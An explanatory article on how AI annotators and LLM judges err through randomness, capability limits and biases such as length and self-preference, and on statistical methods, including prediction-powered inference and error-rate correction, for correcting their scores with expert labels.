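# Capability limits and bias in AI annotation and grading

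## What AI labelling is and how a label can be wrong

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to requests. Since about 2023, researchers, schools and AI companies have used these models to label texts, a job people used to do by hand. The label may be a category, such as "toxic" for a post, or a mark, such as 4 for an essay. A model used this way is an AI labeller. It is an AI annotator when it sorts texts into categories, for a research project or to train another program, and an AI judge when it scores or compares answers written by people or other models. The gold label is the label that counts as correct, and experts or trained assistants usually set it.

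### Annotating and judging

An annotator works from a codebook, a written set of instructions that defines the categories. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) uses one to classify tweets as relevant or irrelevant to content moderation, meaning the way platforms decide what users may post. A tweet about Twitter's rules for removing posts is relevant. A tweet by Donald Trump that Twitter has marked as disputed is irrelevant, because it is moderated content but does not discuss moderation. The annotator reads each tweet and returns a 1 or a 0. Researchers often create categories like these for a single project, and annotators can easily miss the distinction between them even though it is simple to state.

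*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an error that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, made as a judge. Two chatbots had to work out the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. One answered $115 and the other $295, and GPT-4 declared $295 correct. GPT-4 reached the right total when the researchers gave it only the question.

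In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. In single scoring, the judge gives one answer at a time a score, often from 1 to 10. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), adds a third format, in which the judge ranks a longer list of answers or selects from it. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Single scores require fewer judgements, but Zheng and colleagues warn that they may miss small differences and may shift when the judge changes.

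Any of these forms can include a rubric, a list of criteria that the user writes into the prompt (the instructions the model receives). It can also include a reference answer, a solution for the judge to compare answers against. In 2023, GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. The figure fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt contained a reference answer. GPT-4 had written the reference answers itself in a separate step, so they helped because they were written without the wrong answers in view, not because they added outside knowledge.

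### Why the practice spread

Two studies from 2023 did much to make AI labelling respectable. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so their numbers are out of date, but later authors still cite them to justify the practice.

Gilardi and colleagues compared gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Both labelled tweets and news articles, 6,183 in total, using the same codebook. ChatGPT was more accurate by about 25 percentage points on average. It cost less than a third of a cent per label, roughly one-thirtieth of what the crowd workers cost.

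"Accuracy" here meant agreement with trained political science students, measured only on texts where both students who read the text had chosen the same label. This excluded the texts the students disagreed on, which were presumably the hard ones. Even so, ChatGPT's accuracy on the yes-or-no relevance tasks ranged from 59% to 83%, too low for it to replace the students. The study supports little beyond the claim in its title, that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers.

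In the other study, which concerned judging, Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, 80 questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, each with a follow-up. Six chatbots answered them, and then GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. On the initial questions, GPT-4 and a human chose the same winner 85% of the time, while two humans did so 81% of the time.

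Those percentages leave out ties, and the researchers counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie whenever it changed after they swapped the order of the answers. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement also rose from about 70% when the two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much stronger. The humans reported which answer they preferred, so on a question with a right answer, a judge can agree with them and still be wrong, as the bookshop sum illustrates.

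### Chance, ceiling and bias

A label can be wrong by chance. Language models pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. When Gilardi and colleagues ran ChatGPT twice at the default temperature, the two runs gave the same label 91% of the time on average, and 97% at a lower temperature. The trained students who set the gold labels agreed with each other 79% of the time. ChatGPT was more consistent than the students, but it still repeated the same errors on a good share of the tweets.

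A label can also be wrong because of the capability ceiling, the limit that the labeller's knowledge and reasoning place on its accuracy. A model that cannot follow a proof has no sound basis for marking it, and a model that does not know what a specialist term means will mislabel texts when the right label depends on that term. Labellers can also perform below their ceiling, as GPT-4 did when it wrongly graded the bookshop sum despite being able to do it.

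The remaining source of error is bias, a tendency to err in one direction. For a judge that gives scores, judge bias is the average gap between the score it gives and the true score. A judge may be lenient in general, or it may favour longer answers, the answer it reads first, or answers from its own family of models (self-preference). *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reviews evidence for both lasting kinds of error in annotation, which are biases that probably come from training and weakness in specialised fields. The two can look alike in a judge's output, but they need different remedies. A more capable model or a good reference answer raises the capability limit but does not necessarily remove a bias.

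*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses terms from social science, treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Repeating the scoring reduces only random error. Suppose each score is the true value plus the judge's bias plus noise. Averaging many scores for the same answer brings the noise close to zero but leaves the bias unchanged. With a hundred scores, the typical size of the noise falls to a tenth.

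For categories, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. Voting favours the label the model gives most often, so it can reduce accuracy when that label is wrong. If a model labels a text correctly in 70% of runs, and the runs are independent, the majority of five runs is right 84% of the time. If the model is right in only 30% of runs because the text is too hard for it, the majority of five is right 16% of the time.

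In practice, repeated voting changes accuracy little either way. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tests it on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, while random guessing would get 50%. The model's errors across repeated runs correlated at 0.94 or more, where 1 would mean the same mistakes every time.

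Using several different judges removes part of the bias. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score each other's answers to MT-Bench. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 7.91 out of 10 when Qwen 2.5 7B was the judge and 9.71 when Gemini 3 Flash was, each with a margin of error below 0.2. Adding more questions would shrink those margins but not the 1.8-point gap. Averaging the scores of all five judges cancels each judge's deviation from the panel's mean, but any bias that all five share remains in that mean, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

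Shared errors turn out to be common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven developers, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent judges would all have failed together on fewer than one. To express this as a number of votes, Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics:

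effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and r at 0.391, the result is 2.18. As k grows the formula approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best single member scored 71.8%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder case on a different task, where ten openly available models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The number evidently depends on the panel and the task, but in both studies a unanimous verdict was much weaker evidence than it would have been from the same number of independent judges.

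### Measuring the errors

The simplest measure of a labeller is its agreement rate, the share of items where its label matches the gold label. This rate can mislead badly when one category is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, and a model flags 50 texts, 30 of which are toxic.

| | Model: toxic | Model: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gold label: toxic** | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| **Gold label: not toxic** | 20 | 880 | 900 |
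| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two sets of labels match on 30 + 880 = 910 texts, an agreement rate of 91%. A program that never flagged any text would reach 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The model labels 5% of texts toxic, and 10% are toxic according to the gold labels. If the two sets of labels were independent, they would agree on "toxic" for 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of texts and on "not toxic" for 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, or 86% in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (91 − 86) / (100 − 86), or about 0.36. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

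Two further rates show which kinds of error the model makes. The true positive rate is the share of toxic texts that the model flags, here 30 of 100, or 30%. The model therefore misses 70% of toxic texts despite its 91% agreement. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 20 of 900, or 2.2%.

Unlike these two rates, agreement and kappa depend on the share of texts that are toxic. If half the texts are toxic, agreement for the same model with the same two rates drops to 64% and kappa to 0.28. If only 1% are toxic, agreement rises to 97% but kappa falls to 0.16. Comparing kappas from studies with different shares of toxic texts is therefore risky.

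*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by researchers at Meta, gives a real example of the same problem. Two judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 items, of which 83 were violations. Judge A found 63 of them and Judge B found 47. Judge B still had the higher agreement rate, 90% against 85%, because it raised only 69 false alarms, compared with Judge A's 133. Kappa, calculated from the same counts, is also higher for Judge B, at 0.42 against 0.38.

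Which judge is better depends on the purpose. Collot and colleagues wanted to compare how often different models break the rules, and they show that a judge used for this should be assessed by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The difference it measures between two models is the real difference multiplied by this number, which is 0.278 in the toxicity example. If one chatbot is toxic in 10% of its answers and another in 20%, the judge will label 5% and 7.8% of their answers toxic.

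This arithmetic assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both chatbots. If the rates differ, the error is called differential, and the judge can report a difference between the chatbots where none exists. For example, if both chatbots are toxic in 10% of answers, but the judge catches 30% of the toxic answers from one and 60% from the other, it will report toxicity rates of 5% and 8%, with the false positive rate unchanged.

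### Who checks the gold label

All these measures treat the gold label as the truth, but it is also a human judgement, often a majority vote or the choice of two assistants. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used the majority label from 100 annotators, who were sometimes far from unanimous, so a few of the 51 shared "errors" may be fair readings that the majority rejected.

Some gold labels are wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited tests of cybersecurity knowledge and picked out about 1,000 questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated check against published sources found the official answer wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. These questions were already suspicious, so the error rate across the full tests is surely lower. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) describes an expert who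 classified a laboratory test one way, read the models' reasoning for another classification, and concluded that the models were right. On a different laboratory test, the models found the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so disagreement alone does not show which side to correct.

Other items may have no single correct label because competent people, including experts, read them differently. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) finds that forcing one gold label onto such items can lead evaluators to choose a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one they could have chosen.

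Labels can also be wrong because researchers collect them carelessly. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how three papers used SummEval, a well-known set of human ratings of summaries. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5, seeing five summaries at once. The three papers asked AI judges for scores from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, and only one gave the judges the original definition of fluency.

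A labeller's rate of agreement with the gold labels depends on the annotators' mistakes as well as its own. If 5% of the gold labels are wrong, a labeller that is right about every item will score 95%, and one that has learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes can score higher.

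## Mathematical limits on what a judge's scores can tell us

A judge that makes errors can still be useful if its users can correct for them, usually by having experts grade some of the same answers to measure how far off the judge's scores are. Expert labels are expensive, so the judge's value depends on how many of them it saves. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, it can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

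Their analysis treats every answer as either right or wrong. It also covers comparisons, where "right" means better than a rival's answer, and safety tests, where it means safe. Three numbers describe how a judge grades a particular model:

- b is the model's true score, the share of its answers that are right.
- p is the share of right answers that the judge marks right (the true positive rate).
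- q is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks wrong (one minus the false positive rate).

Agreement and judge bias follow from these:

agreement = b × p + (1 − b) × q

judge bias = (1 − b) × (1 − q) − b × (1 − p)

The judge's bias is the share of all answers that are wrong but pass, minus the share that are right but fail. Take b = 0.90, p = 0.88 and q = 0.58, and suppose the model gives 1,000 answers. The judge passes 792 of the 900 right answers and fails the other 108. It fails 58 of the 100 wrong answers and passes the other 42. It agrees with the gold labels on 850 answers, or 85%. It passes 834 answers, so the model's score is 83.4% instead of 90%, a judge bias of −0.066.

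Both p and q can vary from one model to the next, which makes the error differential. Most of the difficulties below come from this variation.

### Agreement and rankings

A judge with a high agreement rate can still rank models incorrectly, because its errors may not shift every model's score by the same amount. If a judge agrees with the gold labels on a share r of a model's answers, it errs on the remaining 1 − r. The model's score is too high by 1 − r if every error is an undeserved pass, and too low by the same amount if every error is an undeserved fail. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so it guarantees the correct order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r).

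If a judge agrees with the gold labels 85% of the time, the rate GPT-4 reached with human graders on MT-Bench, its score for each model can be off by up to 15 points. Agreement alone then guarantees the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. For example, a model with a true score of 90 could come out at 75, while one with a true score of 65 could come out at 80. Dorner and colleagues note that leading models often differ by only a few points. To guarantee their order from agreement alone, a judge would need to agree with the gold labels more than 99% of the time on every model.

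That is the worst case, and a real judge may do much better. But errors in opposite directions arise naturally when a judge is weaker than the models it grades. Suppose a judge grades answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model X is right on the same 80 questions and 5 more, and model Y on the same 80 and 15 more.

| | Model X | Model Y |
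|---|---|---|
| Right, same answer as the judge | 80 | 80 |
| Right, different answer from the judge | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong, same answer as the judge | 15 | 5 |
| **True score** | 85 | 95 |
| **Score from the judge** | 95 | 85 |

Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. X therefore gains a point whenever it makes the same mistake as the judge, and Y loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. A perfect model would score 80, and an exact copy of the judge would score 100. Dorner and colleagues prove that this kind of judge fully reverses the ranking of any set of models that correctly answer every question it gets right. Adding more questions would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

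With more than two options, models can give different wrong answers, and real models rarely improve on each other so neatly. The researchers tried a realistic case with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Llama-3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right, graded the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. The resulting ranking was far from the correct one, though not fully reversed.

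A much less accurate judge can do better if its errors are unrelated to the models. In another test on MMLU, the researchers simulated a judge that was right on 60% of questions and picked a wrong option at random on the rest. It ranked the models almost perfectly. In the yes-or-no case, a judge that is right 60% of the time regardless of what the model answers gives a model with true score b a score of 0.6b + 0.4(1 − b), which is 0.4 + 0.2b. X's true score of 85 would become 57, and Y's 95 would become 59. The gap shrinks to a fifth of its true size, but Y still scores higher, so enough questions will reveal the difference.

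### Correcting the judge with a few gold labels

The method that Dorner and colleagues analyse is prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023. Experts grade n answers chosen at random. The judge grades those answers and N others, where N is much larger. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Average the judge's scores on the N answers. The result estimates the model's true score plus the judge bias.
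2. On each of the n answers, subtract the judge's score from the expert's score, and average the differences. The result estimates the judge bias with its sign reversed.
3. Add the two results, so that the bias cancels.

Suppose the judge from the first example passes 83.4% of 10,000 answers. Experts pass 179 of another 200 answers, and the judge passes 166 of the same 200. The experts' pass rate is higher by 13/200, or 6.5 points. Adding this to 83.4% gives a corrected estimate of 89.9%, close to the true 90%.

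This estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, but it may not be precise. Its variance, which measures the random error, has two parts:

variance = Var(judge's score) / N + Var(expert's score − judge's score) / n

A large N makes the first part negligible but doesn't reduce the second. In the example, the variance of the expert's score is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. The variance of the difference between the judge's and the expert's scores is larger, about 0.146, because they disagree on 15% of the answers. The corrected estimate is therefore less precise than the plain average of the 200 expert grades. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is 2.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the expert grades alone.

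An improved version avoids this by mixing the two:

estimate = λ × (corrected estimate) + (1 − λ) × (average expert score)

Both estimates are correct on average, so their mixture is too, for any fixed weight λ. The variance of the mixture is smallest when λ equals the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of (1 + n/N) and the variance of the judge's score. Here the best λ is about 0.29, which lowers the standard error to 2.0 points. With the best λ, the mixture is at least as precise as the expert average.

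As N grows without limit, the variance of this mixture approaches the variance of the expert average multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the expert's and the judge's scores. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of labels. To reach the same precision without the judge, experts would have to grade n / (1 − ρ²) answers. The judge therefore multiplies the value of each expert label by at most

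savings factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33, and 0.9 gives 5.3. In the example, ρ² is about 0.14 and the factor is about 1.16, so 200 expert labels combined with unlimited judge scores are as informative as 232 expert labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same kind of data if it uses only the scores and not the content of the questions.

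### Why the saving stops at a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on the correlation ρ when the judge is no better than the model. If the agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the savings factor cannot exceed two.

A favourable case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge catches every wrong answer but agrees with the gold labels on only 90% of answers overall. The judge then rejects the 10% of answers that are wrong and another 10% that are right, so only half of the answers it rejects are wrong. The savings factor is 1.8. If both rates rise to 99%, the judge rejects only 2% of answers, but half of those are still right, and the savings factor is 1.98.

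In most cases the savings factor is lower. For yes-or-no questions on which the model is right wherever the judge is right, it cannot exceed 1.125, and for model Y in the earlier example it is about 1.01. High agreement between the judge's verdicts and the true labels does not by itself raise the factor. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random, the verdicts are correct on 90.5% of answers and the judge bias is zero. But the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right, so the savings factor is exactly 1.

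The researchers measured the savings factor in practice using models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, they replaced the official answers with each judge's own. The factor stayed below two, often far below, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama-3 70B. On MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's published verdicts on six models with the majority view of the human graders. Some factors came close to two, but none reached it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the factor stayed below two even when the strongest model tested graded the weakest.

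The researchers also had the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, return the probability it assigned to the model's answer instead of a pass or a fail. This always raised the savings factor on MMLU. The factor slightly exceeded two for Llama-3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. A related proof extends the limit for prediction-powered inference to graded scores of this kind. The factors were measured on models that newer ones have since replaced, but the proofs hold for any judge and model that meet their conditions.

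### Correcting with known error rates

An older correction works from the judge's error rates. It comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and has a long history in medicine, where doctors use imperfect tests to estimate how common a disease is. A judge's observed rate of positive labels mixes correct positives with false alarms:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Solving for the true rate gives

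true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a judge labels 55% of answers toxic, its TPR is 0.9 and its FPR is 0.2, the true rate is (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 50%. If the FPR is really 0.3, the true rate is (0.55 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or about 42%, so an error of 10 percentage points in the FPR changes the result by about 8. The denominator, TPR minus FPR, is the same difference that Collot and colleagues use to compare judges. The smaller it is, the more the correction magnifies any error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for AI judges, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the error rates.

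When the error rates come from the same random sample of expert labels, this is a poor use of the sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has lower variance in large samples. Their formulas give the following results for the example with b = 0.90, p = 0.88 and q = 0.58, assuming 200 expert labels and unlimited judge scores.

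| Method | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −6.6 | 0 |
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 0 | 2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 0 | 2.0 |
| Correction by error rates | about 0 | 5.3 |

The last method does badly because it divides by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0.46 here. The division raises the random error in the two estimated rates from about 2.4 points to 5.3. About 80% of the variance comes from the true positive rate, which applies to the 90% of answers that are right.

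The error rates need not come from the same sample, so if an earlier study has already measured them, a new model may need no expert labels at all. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the precision possible when the judge's error rates are known exactly. With 200 expert labels and 10,000 judge scores, the savings factor in the example would be 7.9 instead of 1.16, and it keeps growing with the number of judge scores. Correcting a judge takes many expert labels because its error rates have to be learned again for each new model.

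Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when a judge's error rates on one model are used to correct its scores for another. Suppose a judge labels 55% of each of two chatbots' answers toxic, and its false positive rate is 0.2 on one and 0.3 on the other. The true toxicity rates are 50% and 42%, but correcting both scores with the same error rates produces a tie. In a simulation, Fiedler gave one model a true lead of 5 points and set the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate at 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other. Using the same correction for both models gave a result further from the truth than the judge's raw scores.

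The same study tested real models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, each judge's TPR − FPR was fairly similar for the two models. In biology, Mistral Large's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and Gemma 4 31B showed a gap of similar size. The shared correction could then put the wrong model ahead in biology, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring TPR − FPR separately for each model before sharing a correction, which uses some of the labels that sharing was supposed to save.

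Researchers do not always have the labels for that check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified whether points raised by two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The study measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs that all included an AI reviewer, then assumed that the same rates applied to pairs of human reviewers. It describes this assumption as plausible but untested.

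Small samples can make the corrected rates impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether films and products that a model recommended existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula cannot recover a positive rate from zero, because it only rescales what the judge reports. Uncertainty about the gold labels also carries over into the corrected rate. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, the correction lowered the share of educational posts from 23.3% to 19.5%, but the result was 12.7% with one annotator's labels as gold and 24.0%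 with the other's.

Shen and colleagues, at University College London and Google DeepMind, try to make the correction more stable. They estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's TPR and FPR together by maximum likelihood, choosing the three values that make the observed labels most probable. They add the constraint that the TPR and FPR must fall within plausible ranges calculated from the expert labels. These ranges are 75% credible intervals, so they narrow as the number of expert labels grows.

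The gains were modest in two tests. Llama 3.1 8B looked for errors by a small model that classified comments as toxic, and Llama 3.3 70B looked for unsafe answers by Alpaca 7B, a model from 2023. The constraints reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more expert labels would achieve. A version that first groups the answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% when labels were scarce. The researchers use the same expert labels to set the ranges and to fit the model, which their theory does not cover.

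### Removing bias without gold labels

Many judges favour longer answers, for instance. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the size of such a bias cannot be estimated from the judge's pairwise verdicts alone. Users therefore cannot avoid the cost of experts by estimating the effect of length from those verdicts and subtracting it.

They start from a standard model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a quality, and the judge's preference for answer A over answer B depends on the difference in quality. The corrected version adds a term for length:

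preference for A over B = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

Here c is the strength of the judge's preference for length. Suppose one answer is long (length 1) and the other short (length 0), and the observed preference for the long one is 1. The long answer may be better by 1, with c = 0, or worse by 1, with c = 2. Both cases predict the same verdicts. In general, adding k times its length to each answer's quality and subtracting k from c leaves every prediction unchanged.

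The result does not depend on the amount of data. Xu and colleagues collected verdicts from four judges on 48 sets of answers and refitted the model with different values of c. The fit stayed the same to four decimal places, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons. Users can, however, separate a preference for the answer shown first from the effect of quality by showing the same pair in both orders.

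The result of correcting a judge's scores for length depends on an assumption built into the software, typically that length and quality are unrelated. That assumption suits the adversarial pairs in LLMBar, a dataset designed to mislead judges. In one adversarial group, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although the longer answer was better in only 13%. Correcting for length and formatting raised agreement with the gold labels from 58% to 86%. The correction used gold labels to learn how much to subtract, so this gain shows that the bias was real, but not that it could have been removed without those labels.

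On SummEval, a set of human-rated news summaries, longer summaries tend to be better. When the method corrected for length there without gold labels, it found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, the share of the best answers it found fell from 58% to 52%. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. A user without gold labels cannot directly measure that correlation.

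Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to write a short and a long version of each answer with the same content. Quality is then equal within each pair, so the judge's preference between the two versions reveals c. This works only when the user controls how the answers are written. The other is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trials. But the test was conservative, and even with 40 labels, only 59% of corrections passed in sets where length was misleading.

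How much the correction helps depends on the judge. On test answers whose length was unrelated to quality by design, five cheaper judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, found 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers with the correction than without it. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all of the best answers without the correction, but each graded only one to three sets of answers.

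In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) study when a judge's scores determine the true ranking of models without gold labels. Scores with two levels, such as right and wrong, do so if the judge has the same error rates on every model and passes right answers more often than wrong ones. The share of answers it passes then rises with the share that are right, so the order is correct even though the true scores remain unknown. The judge of X and Y fails both conditions, since it passes all the wrong answers, 94% of X's right answers and only 84% of Y's. With at least two judges and four models, the scores still determine the ranking if each judge has different error rates on its own answers.

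With three or more levels, these conditions are no longer enough, even with unlimited data. Suppose a judge grades two models from 1 to 3. It gives model A a 1 on 20% of answers, a 2 on 60% and a 3 on 20%. For model B the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. The judge could have either of two flaws, each the same for both models.

| | Judge's average | True average if the judge gives a 2 to a fifth of the answers that deserve a 3 | True average if the judge gives a 1 to a fifth of the answers that deserve a 2 |
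|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.15 |
| Model B | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.05 |

The judge's scores are identical under both flaws, even though B is better under one and A is better under the other. Five- and ten-point scales, which are common in AI grading, have the same problem. Rankings of very different models may still be safe, because no plausible flaw in the judge would reverse them. For closer models, Vossler and colleagues recommend recalculating the ranking under a range of assumptions about the judge and reporting how much it changes.

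### When the assumptions fail

The limit of two applies when judging is about as hard as answering, so that a judge weaker than the model makes at least as many errors as the model. If judging is easier, the limit rises. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many errors as the model can have a savings factor of up to four, and a judge with a tenth as many can have a factor of up to twenty. Actual savings may be much lower. Whether judging is easier than answering has to be tested by experiment, and the answer differs between tasks.

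A judge that is weaker overall than the model it grades may still be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. It never exceeded two when GPT-4 judged stronger models, but it did in six subjects when the slightly stronger Claude judged GPT-4.

Prediction-powered inference also requires that the answers experts grade be chosen at random. Suppose the experts check only the answers that the judge passed. In the running example, the judge passes 83.4% of answers, and about 5% of those are wrong. A team that took this as the judge's overall bias would lower its estimate to 78%, further from the true 90%, because the experts never saw the right answers that the judge had failed. A team can sample some answers more often than others if it knows each answer's chance of selection and weights the grades accordingly. An audit from another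 setting is not a substitute. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) rejects the use of a separate audit of 288 rows because nothing showed that the errors found there would carry over.

The limit of two also applies only to unbiased methods, and a biased one can be more accurate when labels are scarce. In the running example, the judge's raw score is 6.6 points too low. The average of 20 expert grades has a standard error of 6.7 points, so with 20 expert labels or fewer, the raw score has the lower mean squared error. The constrained method of Shen and colleagues makes a milder version of this trade-off, accepting a small bias for a larger reduction in variance. They show that if the constraints fix the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values, the bias remains however many labels the user collects, while the advantage in variance shrinks. Beyond a certain number of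 labels, the unbiased methods are therefore more accurate. When failures are rare, most of the constrained method's bias comes from an error in the assumed false positive rate.

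## Experiments on whether a judge must know the answer

The factor-of-two limit on what a judge can save rests on the assumption that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. For people, judging is often easier, since anyone with an answer key can mark a quiz. Experiments since 2024 have tested how far the assumption holds for language models.

### Grading with and without a reference answer

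Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues ran the most direct test in *No Free Labels* (2025, revised April 2026). They started from the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, which come with reference answers written by GPT-4. Fifteen of those answers were wrong or inconsistent. For example, GPT-4 lost a minus sign when calculating the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), and gave 0 instead of 3.

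The researchers corrected the references by hand and added BFF-Bench, a set of 160 new questions on business and finance. Financial analysts wrote the questions and reference answers, spending about an hour on each question. One question asks how a telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. The lease runs for two years from April 2023, and the company pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. The accounting standard IFRS 16 lets a company spread the cost of low-value leases evenly, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A judge that does not know this rule could easily accept $3,000, the amount the company actually paid that year.

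Six models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response against the reference and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict, leaving 1,036. They call this set of human judgements VERDICTS.

Five of the six models then graded the same responses as judges under three conditions: with no reference, with a reference the judge had written itself, and with the human reference. Because the judges had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows Cohen's kappa between judge and human graders in the revised version, for responses graded one at a time.

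| Judge | Judge was right: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Judge was wrong: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

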